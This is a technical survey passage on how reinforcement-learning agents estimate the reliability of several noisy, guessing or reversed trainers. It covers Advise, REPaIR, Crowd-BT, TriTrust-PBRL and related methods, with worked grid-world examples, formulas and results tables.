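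The prior $\pi_R$ used by Yamagata and colleagues also has a weakness, because it comes from the Boltzmann rule, which is meant for exploring and gives probabilities that depend on the temperature and the scale of the rewards. Griffith and colleagues used an agent that keeps a probability distribution over each action value, and took $\pi_R$ to be the probability that the action has the highest value. Under the Boltzmann rule, an agent that had learned the exact values for b1 (7, 6, 5 and −11) would still give the action right a probability of only 0.56 at a temperature of 1.5. If every reward were ten times larger, the probability would be 0.999.

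Once the agent has a reliability $C_k$ for each trainer, it combines them as Advise would, by multiplying the policies:

$$\pi(s,a) \propto \pi_R(s,a)\prod_k \left(\frac{C_k}{1-C_k}\right)^{\Delta_k(s,a)}$$

(The 2019 paper prints only $C_k^{\Delta_k}$ inside the product. Because $C_k$ is less than 1, an approval would then lower an action's weight, so anyone implementing the method should use the 2021 formula.)

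The method brings the trainers together only in this last step. Before that, it judges each trainer against the agent's policy and that trainer's verdicts, never against the other trainers. It therefore works with a single trainer, and several trainers don't need to answer any of the same questions, so the conditions on overlapping answers don't apply. Trainers who share a mistake also can't directly raise each other's estimates. But if four good trainers contradict a fifth about a state that the agent doesn't understand yet, the fifth trainer's estimate doesn't change. The method can learn who is reliable only as fast as the agent learns the task, although advice is most useful at the beginning. If the agent is confidently wrong, the method will lower its reliability estimates for the trainers who are right.

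### Two sensors and eight simulated trainers

In the 2019 experiment, a wearable device had to recognise its wearer's activity. Every five seconds, the agent chose between a low-power set of measurements and a more accurate set that used more power. The reward came only at the end of each 20-minute episode and combined the error rate with the power used. The two trainers were programs rather than people. One recognised the activity from motion detectors in the house and the other from depth cameras. Each approved the low-power measurements when they led to the same answer as its own sensors.

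Yamagata and colleagues report that both estimated reliabilities rose as the agent learned, with the cameras slightly ahead. Nobody knew the sensors' true reliabilities, so the experiment can't show whether the estimates were correct. The trainers presumably didn't improve during the run, but the agent's policy did, and it came to agree with them more. With only two actions, the trainers' verdicts alone couldn't show whether their reliabilities were above or below 0.5, so that part of the estimate came entirely from reward.

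The trainers' true reliabilities were known in the 2021 experiment, which Yamagata and colleagues presented at a workshop on safe and robust control. Eight simulated trainers, with reliabilities spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.9, each judged a fifth of the agent's moves in a 5×5 Pac-Man game. Every result is an average over 200 runs of 2,000 games each. All eight estimates converged to the true values. The agent that estimated the reliabilities earned more reward than both an agent that assumed 0.8 for every trainer and one that learned without advice.

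To see how much there was to gain, suppose each of the eight trainers gives one independent verdict on a question with two equally likely answers. Giving everyone a reliability of 0.8 amounts to a majority vote, which is right 62% of the time. Weighting each verdict by the trainer's true reliability raises this to 94%. Dropping the guesser and the three trainers below 0.5 gives 91%, so reading the bad trainers' verdicts in reverse removes about a third of the remaining errors.

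With one trainer at a time, the agent learned faster the further the trainer's reliability was from 0.5. Learning suffered severely when the agent wrongly assumed a reliability of 0.8 instead of estimating it. Yamagata and colleagues also report that an agent that estimated reliability learned nearly as fast as one that knew the true value. However, the simulated errors were equally common in every state, so the experiment could not show any harm from averaging reliability over states.

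### Judging the verdict instead of the trainer

In *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz doubt that errors are spread so evenly. A camera loses sight of an object when the robot's arm is in the way, and a person who doesn't know how far the arm can bend will recommend impossible movements near its limits. The paper therefore presents REPaIR, a filter that judges the feedback on each state-action pair separately, without estimating the trainer's reliability.

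REPaIR stores the highest total reward of any episode that contained the pair and the verdict. It rescales this total so that the lowest such total on record becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The result is the trust in an approval, and one minus the result is the trust in a disapproval. The filter passes on a verdict if its trust is above an upper threshold, reverses it if the trust is below a lower threshold, and discards it if the trust is between the two.

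In b1, suppose the recorded totals run from −11 to 7, and the best episode in which the agent first bumped into the bottom wall earned 6. The trust in an approval of the bump is (6 + 11)/(7 + 11) = 0.94, and the trust in a disapproval is 0.06. With the thresholds that Kessler Faulkner and colleagues chose for Advise, 0.05 and 0.35, the filter keeps the approval and discards the disapproval, although moving right was better. REPaIR can identify moves that lead to disaster, but it does not reliably distinguish the best move from a harmless one.

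The REPaIR filter was tested on a simulated task of placing objects in two bins, with correct feedback in 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the states. Advise with REPaIR, which always assumed a reliability of 0.8, was compared with Advise alone at ten assumed reliabilities from 0.01 to 0.99. When feedback was correct in 40% of states, Advise with REPaIR did significantly better than all ten versions of Advise alone. At the other levels, it did better than five or six of them and worse than up to four. Advise alone did best when its assumed reliability matched the true quality of the feedback. On a real robot arm that learned to grasp a cup, Advise scored 1,788 with REPaIR and 1,680 without it at an assumed reliability of 0.8, but with five runs each the difference was not statistically significant.

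Like every other method in this section that grades trainers by the agent's experience, REPaIR requires a correct reward function. If the reward is wrong, a trainer who knows what the designers wanted will look unreliable.

### One shared truth per state

Erskine and colleagues replaced the separate estimates with a single model. In it, each state has one unknown best action, which all trainers' verdicts refer to, and each trainer has one unknown reliability, which is the same in every state. The agent's policy is still the prior for the best action, but the estimate of each trainer's reliability now also depends on the other trainers' verdicts.

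They fit the model by *variational inference*, which resembles EM but estimates a probability distribution for each reliability instead of a single value. The method alternates between two updates.

1. For each trainer $k$, it counts the verdicts that were probably right, $r_k$, and those that were probably wrong, $w_k$, over all states and actions. The reliability then has a beta distribution with parameters $r_k + 90$ and $w_k + 10$.
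2. For each state, it recalculates the probability that each action is best:

$$q(s,a) \propto \pi_R(s,a)\,\exp\!\Big(\sum_k \Delta_k(s,a)\big[\psi(r_k+90)-\psi(w_k+10)\big]\Big)$$

The digamma function $\psi$ is close to a logarithm for large numbers, so the bracket is roughly the logarithm of the trainer's estimated odds of being right. The second update is therefore Advise for several trainers, adjusted for uncertainty about each trainer's reliability. Once the updates converge, the agent uses $q$ as its policy.

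Sharing the truth across trainers changes the estimate for the trainer who approved the action right three times out of four, which the separate method put at 0.27. Suppose the agent still has no opinion, but two other trainers, with reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, have each approved right once. Their approvals multiply the weight of right by (0.9/0.1) × (0.8/0.2) = 36, which raises its probability from 0.25 to 36/39, or 0.92. With that as the prior, the same four verdicts give the trainer an estimate of about 0.75. The drawback is that trainers who share a mistake now raise one another's estimated reliability, as in the methods based on agreement.

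The numbers 90 and 10 set a prior equivalent to 100 imaginary verdicts, 90 of them correct. This prior makes the solution with every truth reversed very unlikely, but it is much stronger than the priors of 8 or 13 imaginary answers that statisticians suggest for Dawid and Skene's model. One approval from a stranger multiplies an action's weight by about 9.4, more than twice as much as an approval from somebody known to be right 80% of the time. A trainer with a reliability of 0.3 has to give 200 verdicts before the estimate falls to 0.5, even if the agent knows which of them are correct. Until then, the agent follows advice that it should reverse. A simulator can easily produce 200 verdicts, but a person would need much of an hour.

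Erskine and colleagues tested the estimates in Pac-Man, with true reliabilities of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. One agent estimated the reliability and the other always assumed 0.8. The estimating agent did well at all four levels, while the other did poorly when the true reliability was not 0.8. However, the best result came from the agent that assumed 0.8 when that was correct. They conclude that a known reliability is better than an estimated one. This makes sense, since an agent that has to estimate the reliability will weight the early verdicts wrongly. Anyone who has trustworthy figures for a trainer's reliability, for example from test questions, should give them to the agent.

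### Choosing which moves to ask about

Judging moves takes trainers' time, so Erskine and colleagues also let the agent choose which of its moves they judge. After an episode, the agent calculates the probability $p$ that each move it made was the best one. To do this, it multiplies a probability based on the verdicts so far by one based on its own experience. It then divides the product by $1/N$, the starting probability for each of the $N$ actions, because both probabilities already include it.

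To calculate the probability from experience, the agent represents each action's value by a bell curve instead of using the Boltzmann rule. The curve is centred on the current estimate, and its width shrinks as one over the square root of the number of visits. The agent then calculates how likely each action's value is to exceed all the others. An action tried only twice therefore stays uncertain even if its estimated value is high.

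The agent should ask about the moves with the most uncertain status. The usual measure of uncertainty for a yes-or-no matter is its entropy, which is highest when $p$ is one half. But with four actions, a $p$ of one half already means that the agent has a clear favourite, and complete ignorance is $p = 0.25$. Erskine and colleagues therefore rescale the probability first:

$$p' = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)/(N-1)}, \qquad H = -p'\log_2 p' - (1-p')\log_2(1-p')$$

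This *one-vs-all entropy* compares the action with the average of its rivals, and peaks at $p = 1/N$. Applied to the combined probabilities for b1 in the first table, it gives:

| Action | Probability of being best | Ordinary entropy | One-vs-all entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| left | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| down | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| up | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.14 |

With ordinary entropy, the agent would ask about moving right, which the trainer has already approved. The rescaled measure instead selects left, the only move that neither the trainer nor the agent's experience has distinguished from the others. In practice the agent can ask only about moves from its latest episodes, so its questions concern situations it is likely to meet again. The method does not choose which trainer to ask.

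Erskine and colleagues compared three agents on several small games: one without advice, one that asked about randomly chosen moves from its episodes, and one that asked about the moves with the highest one-vs-all entropy. Their four simulated trainers, whose reliabilities ranged from 0.3 to 0.9, judged the moves. Frozen Lake is a grid with holes that the agent must avoid. Map 0 is random and has several routes to the goal, while maps 1 to 3 force the agent through increasingly narrow passages. The table gives the area under the learning curve, averaged over 50 runs of 1,000 episodes. A larger area means faster learning.

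| Game | No advice | Random questions | Entropy-based questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 546.91 | 632.02 | 660.77 |
| Taxi | 201.33 | 209.19 | 209.75 |
| Frozen Lake, map 0 | 0.00 | 32.88 | 34.76 |
| Frozen Lake, map 1 | 0.24 | 38.30 | 38.59 |
| Frozen Lake, map 2 | −0.01 | 31.38 | 35.14 |
| Frozen Lake, map 3 | 0.00 | 19.12 | 26.40 |

In every game, most of the benefit comes from having advice at all. On map 3, the hardest, choosing questions by entropy gives a score 38% higher than choosing them at random, compared with 12% higher on map 2 and 1% on map 1. Erskine and colleagues suggest that choosing questions carefully matters most where there is only one way through. When many routes are good, several actions are almost equally likely to be best, so the entropy stays high even though it hardly matters which of them the agent takes. The 6% gain on the open map 0 doesn't fit this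 pattern well, but it may be noise, since the table gives no margins of error.

The last test was controlling blood glucose in type 1 diabetes, in a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of some preclinical trials. The agent chose among six insulin doses. Five trainers, with reliabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, commented 10% of the time, and an automatic insulin controller supplied the correct answers. The figures are the percentage of time glucose stayed in the target range of 70–180 mg/dL, over 2,000 training episodes and five runs.

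| Simulated patient | No advice | Random questions | Entropy-based questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 36.7 | 49.5 | 54.4 |
| Adolescent | 45.7 | 69.6 | 75.6 |
| Adult | 60.6 | 80.4 | 88.6 |

Here random questions add 13 to 24 percentage points, and choosing questions by entropy adds another 5 to 8. Both agents with advice used the same model of the trainers, so these tables don't show how much the reliability estimates contributed. Only the Pac-Man test with a fixed 0.8 addresses this.

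### The need for discrete states and actions

All versions of Advise count verdicts separately for each state and action, so both have to come from a finite list. Blood glucose is continuous, so Erskine and colleagues divided it into six ranges. They did the same with the carbohydrates in meals, the insulin still active in the body and the time of day. Even this coarse division leaves several thousand state-dose pairs. A finer one would describe the patient better, but it would spread the same number of verdicts over more pairs, as Yamagata and colleagues point out. An approval at 109 mg/dL is also not counted at 111, because the two readings fall in different ranges.

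A trainer's reliability is a single number and would carry over easily to a continuous world. The obstacle is estimating the probability that an action is the best one, which the agent needs before it can count any verdict as right or wrong. Erskine and colleagues plan to combine their method with neural networks, which can estimate values for states that the agent has never visited. Such a network would also have to generalise the trainers' verdicts across states, and it would then generalise their mistakes too.

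## Estimating reliability from comparisons between behaviours

Trainers can compare recorded runs even when the states and actions can't be listed, as with a robot arm that can take infinitely many positions. The system fits a reward function to the trainers' choices, and that function can also score runs nobody has judged. But the agent usually gets no other reward in this setting, so it can't check the trainers against its own experience. The system has to estimate both the reward and the trainers' reliability from the same comparisons.

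### From choices to a reward

Most systems use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that, according to *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), started out as a way to rank competitors in sports. If $R(A)$ is the total reward of run $A$, a trainer prefers $A$ to $B$ with probability

$$\Pr(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(R(A)-R(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

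In the nine-square world, the route from b1 through the right column scores 7 points and the long way round scores 5, so a trainer picks the better route with probability $\sigma(2) = 0.88$. If two runs are equally good, the trainer picks each with probability 0.5. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the runs' totals, so adding the same number to every total doesn't change them.

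The system doesn't know the total reward of each run, so it usually estimates this total with a neural network that assigns a reward to each step. It adds up these rewards over a run and adjusts the network to make the observed choices as probable as possible. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains the agent on the learned reward.

### Reversed answers or signed trust

There are two common ways to give each trainer a parameter. In Crowd-BT, the model of Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, a trainer reports the opposite of the Bradley-Terry choice with probability $1-p_k$. With $\Delta = R(A)-R(B)$,

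$$\Pr(\text{trainer } k \text{ picks } A) = p_k\,\sigma(\Delta) + (1-p_k)\,\sigma(-\Delta)$$

The alternative, *signed trust*, multiplies the reward difference by a number $\alpha_k$ that can be negative:

$$\Pr(\text{trainer } k \text{ picks } A) = \sigma(\alpha_k\,\Delta)$$

A trainer with $p_k = 0.9$ picks the better of the two routes with probability $0.9 \times 0.88 + 0.1 \times 0.12 = 0.80$. A trainer with $\alpha_k = 0.7$ does so with probability $\sigma(1.4) = 0.80$, so this pair can't tell the two models apart. Other pairs can:

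| Rewards of the two runs | Difference | Reversed answers, $p_k = 0.9$ | Signed trust, $\alpha_k = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 6 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| 7 and 5 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 7 and −11 (the pit) | 18 | 0.90 | above 0.99 |

Under Crowd-BT, a trainer gets even the most obvious comparison wrong one time in ten, like someone who sometimes presses the wrong button. Signed trust suits a trainer who pays attention but sees poorly, because mistakes disappear when the reward difference is large. It is GLAD with the size of the reward difference in place of the question's easiness, so it models difficulty without an extra parameter for every question.

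As with verdicts, both models can learn from a trainer who is reliably wrong ($p_k = 0.1$ or $\alpha_k = -0.7$) and ignore one who guesses ($p_k = 0.5$ or $\alpha_k = 0$).

### What Crowd-BT can do

Crowd-BT ranks a fixed list of items, such as documents, instead of learning a reward function. It alternates between fitting the items' scores and fitting the trainers' reliabilities, holding the other fixed each time. Chen and colleagues recommend starting with every trainer at $p_k = 1$, so that the first round is plain Bradley-Terry. They also add an imaginary item that wins once and loses once against every real item, because otherwise an item that wins every comparison would get an infinite score.

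They also give a version that updates the estimates after every answer, and its formulas show which comparisons help to grade a trainer. Suppose the evidence on a trainer is equivalent to eight right answers and two wrong ones, for an estimated reliability of 0.8. If the model gives one run a 0.88 probability of being better and the trainer picks that run, the estimate rises to 0.815. If the trainer picks the other run, it falls to 0.76. When the model rates both runs as equally good, the estimate stays at 0.8 whichever run the trainer picks. The close comparisons that help most with learning the reward are therefore of little use for grading trainers, and the choice of what to ask and whom has to balance these two goals.

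In a simulation with 100 items and 100 trainers, Chen and colleagues collected ten answers for each of 400 random pairs and measured the share of item pairs that each method put in the right order:

| Average reliability | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 88% | 89% | 80% | 54% | 17% | 14% |
| Crowd-BT | 90% | 92% | 87% | 85% | 11% | 12% |

When most trainers are wrong, Crowd-BT recovers the ranking almost perfectly but in reverse order. Starting each trainer's reliability at their score on five pairs with known answers raised Crowd-BT's result from 11% to 90%. Its 85% at an average reliability of 0.50 was probably luck. Bradley-Terry's 54% suggests that the trainers drawn for that test were right slightly more often than wrong. If they had been wrong slightly more often, Crowd-BT would probably have reversed the ranking again.

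Trainers don't have to judge the same pairs for this to work. Chen and colleagues also spread 4,000 answers across pairs in different ways. Crowd-BT ordered 96% of item pairs correctly when 4,000 pairs got one answer each, 89% when 400 pairs got ten each, and 79% when 200 pairs got twenty each. The estimated reliabilities matched the true ones about equally well in all three cases, with a correlation of at least 0.95. Agreement-based methods such as Dawid and Skene's could not have estimated reliability from 4,000 pairs with one answer each. Crowd-BT can compare the trainers because it gives each item a single score, and each item appears in many people's pairs.

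The gain on real judgments was smaller. For 12,728 comparisons of how hard two texts were to read, made by 624 online workers, the best accuracy was 69.8% with Crowd-BT and 68.2% with Bradley-Terry. The workers were mostly good, so there was little to correct. Crowd-BT rated about half of them as perfect, but each had given only about 20 answers, which is weak evidence for such a rating, so a prior would help. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* presents a Bayesian model of this kind with exact update formulas, whereas Chen and colleagues' Bayesian version needs approximations. Crowd-BT is still used as a baseline, for example in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026).

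### TriTrust-PBRL: learning reward and trust together

Hosseini and colleagues apply signed trust to an agent that is still learning. Their method, TriTrust-PBRL (the last four letters stand for preference-based reinforcement learning), extends PEBBLE, an algorithm that alternates between training the agent on a learned reward and collecting comparisons of its recent behaviour. PEBBLE treats all answers alike. TriTrust-PBRL changes only the step that learns the reward, where it minimises

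$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_k \sum_{(A,B)\in D_k}\Big[\,y\ln\sigma(\alpha_k\Delta) + (1-y)\ln\big(1-\sigma(\alpha_k\Delta)\big)\Big]$$

Here $D_k$ is the set of pairs that trainer $k$ judged, and $y$ is 1 if the trainer picked $A$ and 0 if they picked $B$. When every $\alpha_k$ is 1, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

The slope of the loss with respect to a trainer's trust shows how trust changes:

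$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \alpha_k} = \sum_{(A,B)\in D_k}\big[\sigma(\alpha_k\Delta)-y\big]\,\Delta$$

Gradient descent moves the trust in the direction opposite to the gradient. For a trainer with trust 0.7 and the two routes with a difference of 2, picking the better route gives a gradient of $(0.80-1)\times 2 = -0.4$, which raises the trust. Picking the worse one gives $0.80 \times 2 = 1.6$, which lowers the trust by four times as much. The two effects cancel if the trainer picks the better route four times in five, which is the rate that a trust of 0.7 predicts for these routes. A trainer who guesses loses trust until it reaches zero, where right and wrong choices change it by equal amounts. The trust of a trainer who keeps picking the worse route becomes negative.

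The factor $\Delta$ makes the method sensitive to slips. If the trainer once presses the wrong button and picks the run into the pit, the slope is 18, which cancels about 45 correct choices between the two routes. The same slip would have little effect under Crowd-BT, because that model allows for some mistakes on easy pairs.

Minimising this loss directly didn't work well, so Hosseini and colleagues made four changes.

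The loss doesn't fix the scale of the trust values, since doubling every trust and halving every reward gives the same predictions. The method therefore normalises trust by applying tanh to each raw value, which keeps it between −1 and 1, and dividing the results by the largest absolute value among them. Raw trust starts at 0.01 for every trainer, so every normalised trust starts at 1.

*Confidence weights.* In the reward update, the method also multiplies each trainer's loss by a weight proportional to the absolute value of their trust. For four trainers with made-up raw trusts, the calculation goes like this:

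| Trainer | Raw trust | After tanh | Normalised | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| 4 | −0.90 | −0.72 | −0.94 | 1.31 |

An answer's influence on the reward scales with the weight times the normalised trust. For trainer 3, this product is 0.4% of trainer 1's. Without the weight it would be nearly 7%, and the combined influence of many guessers would add up. Trainer 4 keeps a large weight, and their negative trust reverses their answers.

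The reward update holds the trust values constant, and the trust update holds the reward differences constant. Otherwise the system could lower the loss by shifting weight towards trainers who are easy to predict, without learning anything about the task.

*A reward that starts at zero.* At first the network gives every run the same reward, so all the differences are zero and the trust values barely change. Every trainer's answers influence the reward equally, which makes the first reward update in effect a vote. If more trainers are reliable than reversed, the reward starts out in the right direction, and later updates increase trust in the trainers who agree with it.

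### What the comparisons determine

Hosseini and colleagues prove that comparisons can determine both the reward and the trust values, up to a shift and a common factor, under two conditions:

1. *The runs are connected.* It is possible to get from any run to any other through pairs that some trainer with non-zero trust has compared.
2. *The trainers are connected.* Two trainers count as linked if they judged the same pair and its two runs have different rewards. These links have to join all the trainers with non-zero trust into a single network.

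Then any two solutions that predict the same answers satisfy, for some number $a \neq 0$ and some number $b$,

$$R' = aR + b, \qquad \alpha_k' = \alpha_k / a$$

The proof uses the fact that a trainer's answers to a pair determine only the product $\alpha_k\Delta$. Suppose trainer 1 picks the better route 80% of the time and trainer 2 does so 67% of the time. The logarithms of the odds are 1.4 and 0.7, so trainer 1's trust is twice trainer 2's, whatever the reward difference is. But the two trusts could be 0.7 and 0.35 with a difference of 2, 1.4 and 0.7 with a difference of 1, or −0.7 and −0.35 with a difference of −2, so the answers determine only the ratio of the trusts. Normalisation rules out every choice of $a$ except 1 and −1, and we need the reliable majority to resolve the remaining sign ambiguity.

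The most consistent trainer therefore gets a normalised trust of 1, even if every trainer is close to guessing. The tanh step also squeezes large values together, so raw trusts of 2 and 4 become 0.96 and 1.00. TriTrust-PBRL sorts trainers into reliable, useless and reversed more than it measures how reliable each one is.

The second condition is stricter than necessary. Suppose trainer 1 compares $A$ with $B$ and $B$ with $C$, with log odds of 1.4 and 0.7, while trainer 2 compares only $A$ with $C$, with log odds of 1.05. They have no pair in common, but trainer 1's log odds for $A$ over $C$ must be $1.4 + 0.7 = 2.1$, so trainer 2's trust is half of trainer 1's. Trainers therefore only need to judge overlapping sets of runs in this way, which explains how Crowd-BT could work with one answer per pair.

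In their robot experiments, each trainer judged pairs that no other trainer saw, so the theorem doesn't apply. Only the reward network connects the trainers. If it learns from trainer 1's answers to reward moving forward, the system can use its scores to grade trainer 4 on runs that only trainer 4 has seen. Hosseini and colleagues say this helps the optimisation but doesn't prove identifiability. How well it works depends on how much the runs have in common and how the network generalises.

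### Tests with and without a reliable majority

Hosseini and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data without an agent. Each simulated trainer judged its own set of 256 pairs and was reliable (trust 1), guessing (trust 0) or reversed (trust −1). They ran each test 200 times and counted a run as correct if the learned reward had a correlation above 0.5 with the true one.

| Four trainers | Reward starts at zero | Reward starts large and random |
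|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 guessing | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

When trust started at zero and most trainers were reliable, the reliable trainers' normalised trust averaged 0.88 if the other trainer guessed and 0.84 if the other trainer reversed their answers. The guesser's trust was near zero, and the reversed trainer's was −0.84. With three reversed trainers, the method learned the opposite of the true reward every time.

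Hosseini and colleagues say the random start did poorly because the first trust updates favour whichever trainers happen to agree with a random reward. If so, the method would be right about half the time when no trainer is reversed, but it was right only 18% of the time, and never with an even larger random start. A more likely cause is the small initial trust of 0.01. Judged against a large random reward, everybody's answers look like guesses, so the updates lower everybody's trust, and a small drop is enough to take it below zero. The system then reverses all the answers, including the good ones. The starting reward doesn't have to be exactly zero, though. With random differences of about the size that a freshly initialised network typically gives, the method still found the right direction at least 92% of the time when reliable trainers outnumbered reversed ones.

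They then tried all 66 mixtures of reliable trainers, reversed trainers and guessers in a group of ten. When reliable trainers outnumbered reversed ones, the method found the right direction in about 99% of runs. It did no better than chance when the two numbers were equal, and it learned the reversed reward when reversed trainers outnumbered reliable ones. Guessers hardly affected the result unless the two numbers were close. A trainer who reversed answers at random half of the time got a trust near zero, as a guesser would.

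These artificial tests probably overstate how well the method works. The true reward had a known mathematical form with only 16 unknown numbers, so each trainer's 256 answers alone would largely determine it. A neural network has far more freedom to fit one trainer's runs without affecting its scores for another's.

The robot tests are more realistic, though their trainers were also simulated. In Sweep-Into, a simulated arm has to push an object into a hole, and three reliable trainers and one reversed trainer compared its attempts. TriTrust-PBRL succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for an agent that learned from the true reward. PEBBLE's success rate stayed near zero. RIME, which filters out suspicious answers one at a time, reached about half of TriTrust-PBRL's rate, but Hosseini and colleagues point out that it was not designed for a trainer who is consistently wrong. When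 a guesser replaced the reversed trainer, every method learned the task and the gap between them narrowed.

Replacing a guesser with a reversed trainer often raised the score. In a walking task with 500 comparisons, the score was 533 with two reliable trainers, two guessers and one reversed trainer, and 263 with two reliable trainers and three guessers. The same held in three of the four mixtures where this comparison was possible.

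TriTrust-PBRL's experiments also include a Dawid-Skene baseline, which keeps the same reward network but replaces signed trust with the reversed-answer model. On the walking task, the baseline reached about 850, compared with 950 for TriTrust-PBRL, and fell to about 700 near the end. This isn't good evidence that signed trust is the better model, because the simulated trainers had a trust of 1, 0 or −1, and the reversed-answer model can represent all three exactly, with $p_k$ at 1, 0.5 and 0. The difference must come from the training procedure. TriTrust-PBRL without its confidence weights levelled off at about 550, well below the baseline, so the weights probably matter more than the choice between the two formulas.

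### Other methods that learn from comparisons

Other methods pool several people's answers to each question. Zhang and Kashima (2021), in *Batch Reinforcement Learning from Crowds*, argue that giving each trainer a single reliability ignores useful evidence. Their model, Deep Crowd-BT, uses a second neural network to estimate the reliability of each answer from who gave it, what others said about the same pair of runs, and how the current reward model scores the two runs. If the scores are far apart and a trainer calls the runs equally good, the answer counts as less reliable than it would if the scores were close.

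The Deep Crowd-BT experiments used 2,500 simulated trainers who were right 70% of the time on average. Each judged at most 20 pairs of clips from Atari games, and each pair got up to ten answers. Agents trained with Deep Crowd-BT learned faster than agents trained with Bradley-Terry or majority votes on all four games, and scored higher on two. When the simulated trainers were wrong, they chose at random between the two wrong answers, so the tests included nobody who systematically reversed the comparison. Using the reward model as evidence of reliability is also circular, because the model is trained on the same answers it helps to grade, and at the start all of them are treated as correct. An early mistake that many trainers share could make later, correct answers look unreliable.

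*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) has every trainer judge every pair of behaviours. It builds a table of the covariances between trainers' answers and uses the table's leading eigenvector, the single set of numbers whose products best reproduce the table, as the trainers' voting weights. The reward model then learns from the weighted votes. Trainers who oppose the majority get negative weights, so their votes count in reverse.

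The method ranks trainers correctly but can give the weaker ones too much weight when the crowd is small. For the three trainers with skills of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, the weights come out in the ratio 1 to 0.98 to 0.50, because the table also contains each trainer's own variance, which is the same for all three. With these weights, any two trainers would outvote the third, so the result would be the same as a majority vote. This error shrinks as the crowd grows. Chhan and colleagues simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15, and in most cases their method beat a majority vote, especially when trainers' error rates differed widely. However, crowds of this size mean collecting 7 to 15 answers per question, and Chen and colleagues' simulation suggests that the same number of answers would often teach more if spread over different pairs.

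Hosseini and colleagues also compare their method with several recent ones. Czempin, Freedman and colleagues (2025) multiply the reward difference by each trainer's expertise, which can depend on the situation but can't be negative. They rely on a set of trusted answers to decide which version of the model to keep. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) use EM to estimate the scores of a fixed list of items together with each worker's competence, and they consider workers who answer in reverse.

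Two methods from 2026 apply the same idea to language models, with written responses as the runs. RE-PO uses a procedure like EM to estimate each person's reliability and the probability that each answer is correct, and it weights the training updates accordingly. RGPO estimates a consensus from inconsistent answers and scales the updates by how much reliable people agree with it. As Hosseini and colleagues describe them, both methods change how much an answer counts but never reverse it. RGPO presumably needs several people to judge the same responses to find a consensus. RE-PO may not need this, because it estimates a probability for each answer.

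| Method | Must trainers judge the same pairs? | Can it reverse a trainer's answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd-BT | no, but they must judge overlapping sets of items | yes |
| TriTrust-PBRL | not in practice, though its theorem assumes it | yes |
| Deep Crowd-BT | not strictly, but it gains from shared pairs | possible, untested |
| Crowd-PrefRL | yes, every pair | yes |
| Czempin and colleagues | no, since each answer has its own term in the model | no |
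| Shejole and colleagues | probably not, since the items are shared | yes |

### Trainers who want different things

All of these methods fit one reward to everybody, so a trainer who has different preferences looks unreliable. Suppose people often stand in the right column of the grid, and only trainer 4 takes 4 points off any run that passes through it. For the other trainers, the route through the right column is worth 7 and the long way round is worth 5, while for trainer 4 the values are 3 and 5. On these two routes, trainer 4's answers fit a trust of exactly −1. The system therefore treats trainer 4 as reversed and counts each of their requests to avoid the right column as evidence for using it.

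Suppose that half of trainer 4's comparisons are between the long way round and a run into the pit, where all the trainers agree. The trust that fits best is then about 0.17, which makes trainer 4 look close to guessing, although trainer 4 judges as consistently as the others. The fit is also wrong about both kinds of question. It predicts that trainer 4 will pick the right column 59% of the time, when the true figure is 12%, and will make a mistake about the pit 6% of the time, when trainer 4 practically never does. Crowd-BT has the same problem and would give trainer 4 a reliability of 0.64.

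Chhan and colleagues assume that at least 51% of the crowd shares one idea of what the agent should do. When people's goals differ, this assumption makes the largest group's goal count as the truth. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that plain Bradley-Terry, with unlimited data and no restriction on the reward, instead ranks options by their Borda score, the probability that a random trainer prefers an option to a random alternative. Suppose 60% of trainers rank three options X, Y, Z and 40% rank them Y, Z, X. Nobody ranks Y last, and it wins 70% of its comparisons, while X wins 60% and Z wins 20%, so Bradley-Terry puts Y first.

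Adding reliabilities changes the winner. Crowd-BT fits these answers best by treating the 40% as reversed, which turns their votes for Y over Z into votes for Z over Y. The fit puts X far ahead and has Y beating Z only 60% of the time, even though every trainer prefers Y to Z. Whether a compromise or the majority's favourite should win is a value judgement, but here a parameter meant to correct mistakes determines the winner without anyone having made that judgement.

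With three groups, there may be no reward that fits their combined preferences. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, analyse the case where two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Three trainers who rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB produce this pattern. No set of scores can reproduce the cycle, because the three score differences must add up to zero while the three log odds add up to $3\ln 2$. Bradley-Terry gives all three options the same score.

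From these nine answers, Crowd-BT infers that the trainers differ in reliability, but the answers don't show which trainer is reliable. If A is far ahead of B and C, trainer 1 is always right, trainer 2 is always wrong and trainer 3 guesses, the answers are 16 times as probable as they are with equal scores. Rotating the roles gives two more fits that are just as good, so the starting values alone decide who counts as reliable. A more detailed reward model doesn't solve the problem either. Dong and colleagues show that richer features let the model represent more of what people care about, but also expose more cycles that no single reward can fit. On real preference datasets, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

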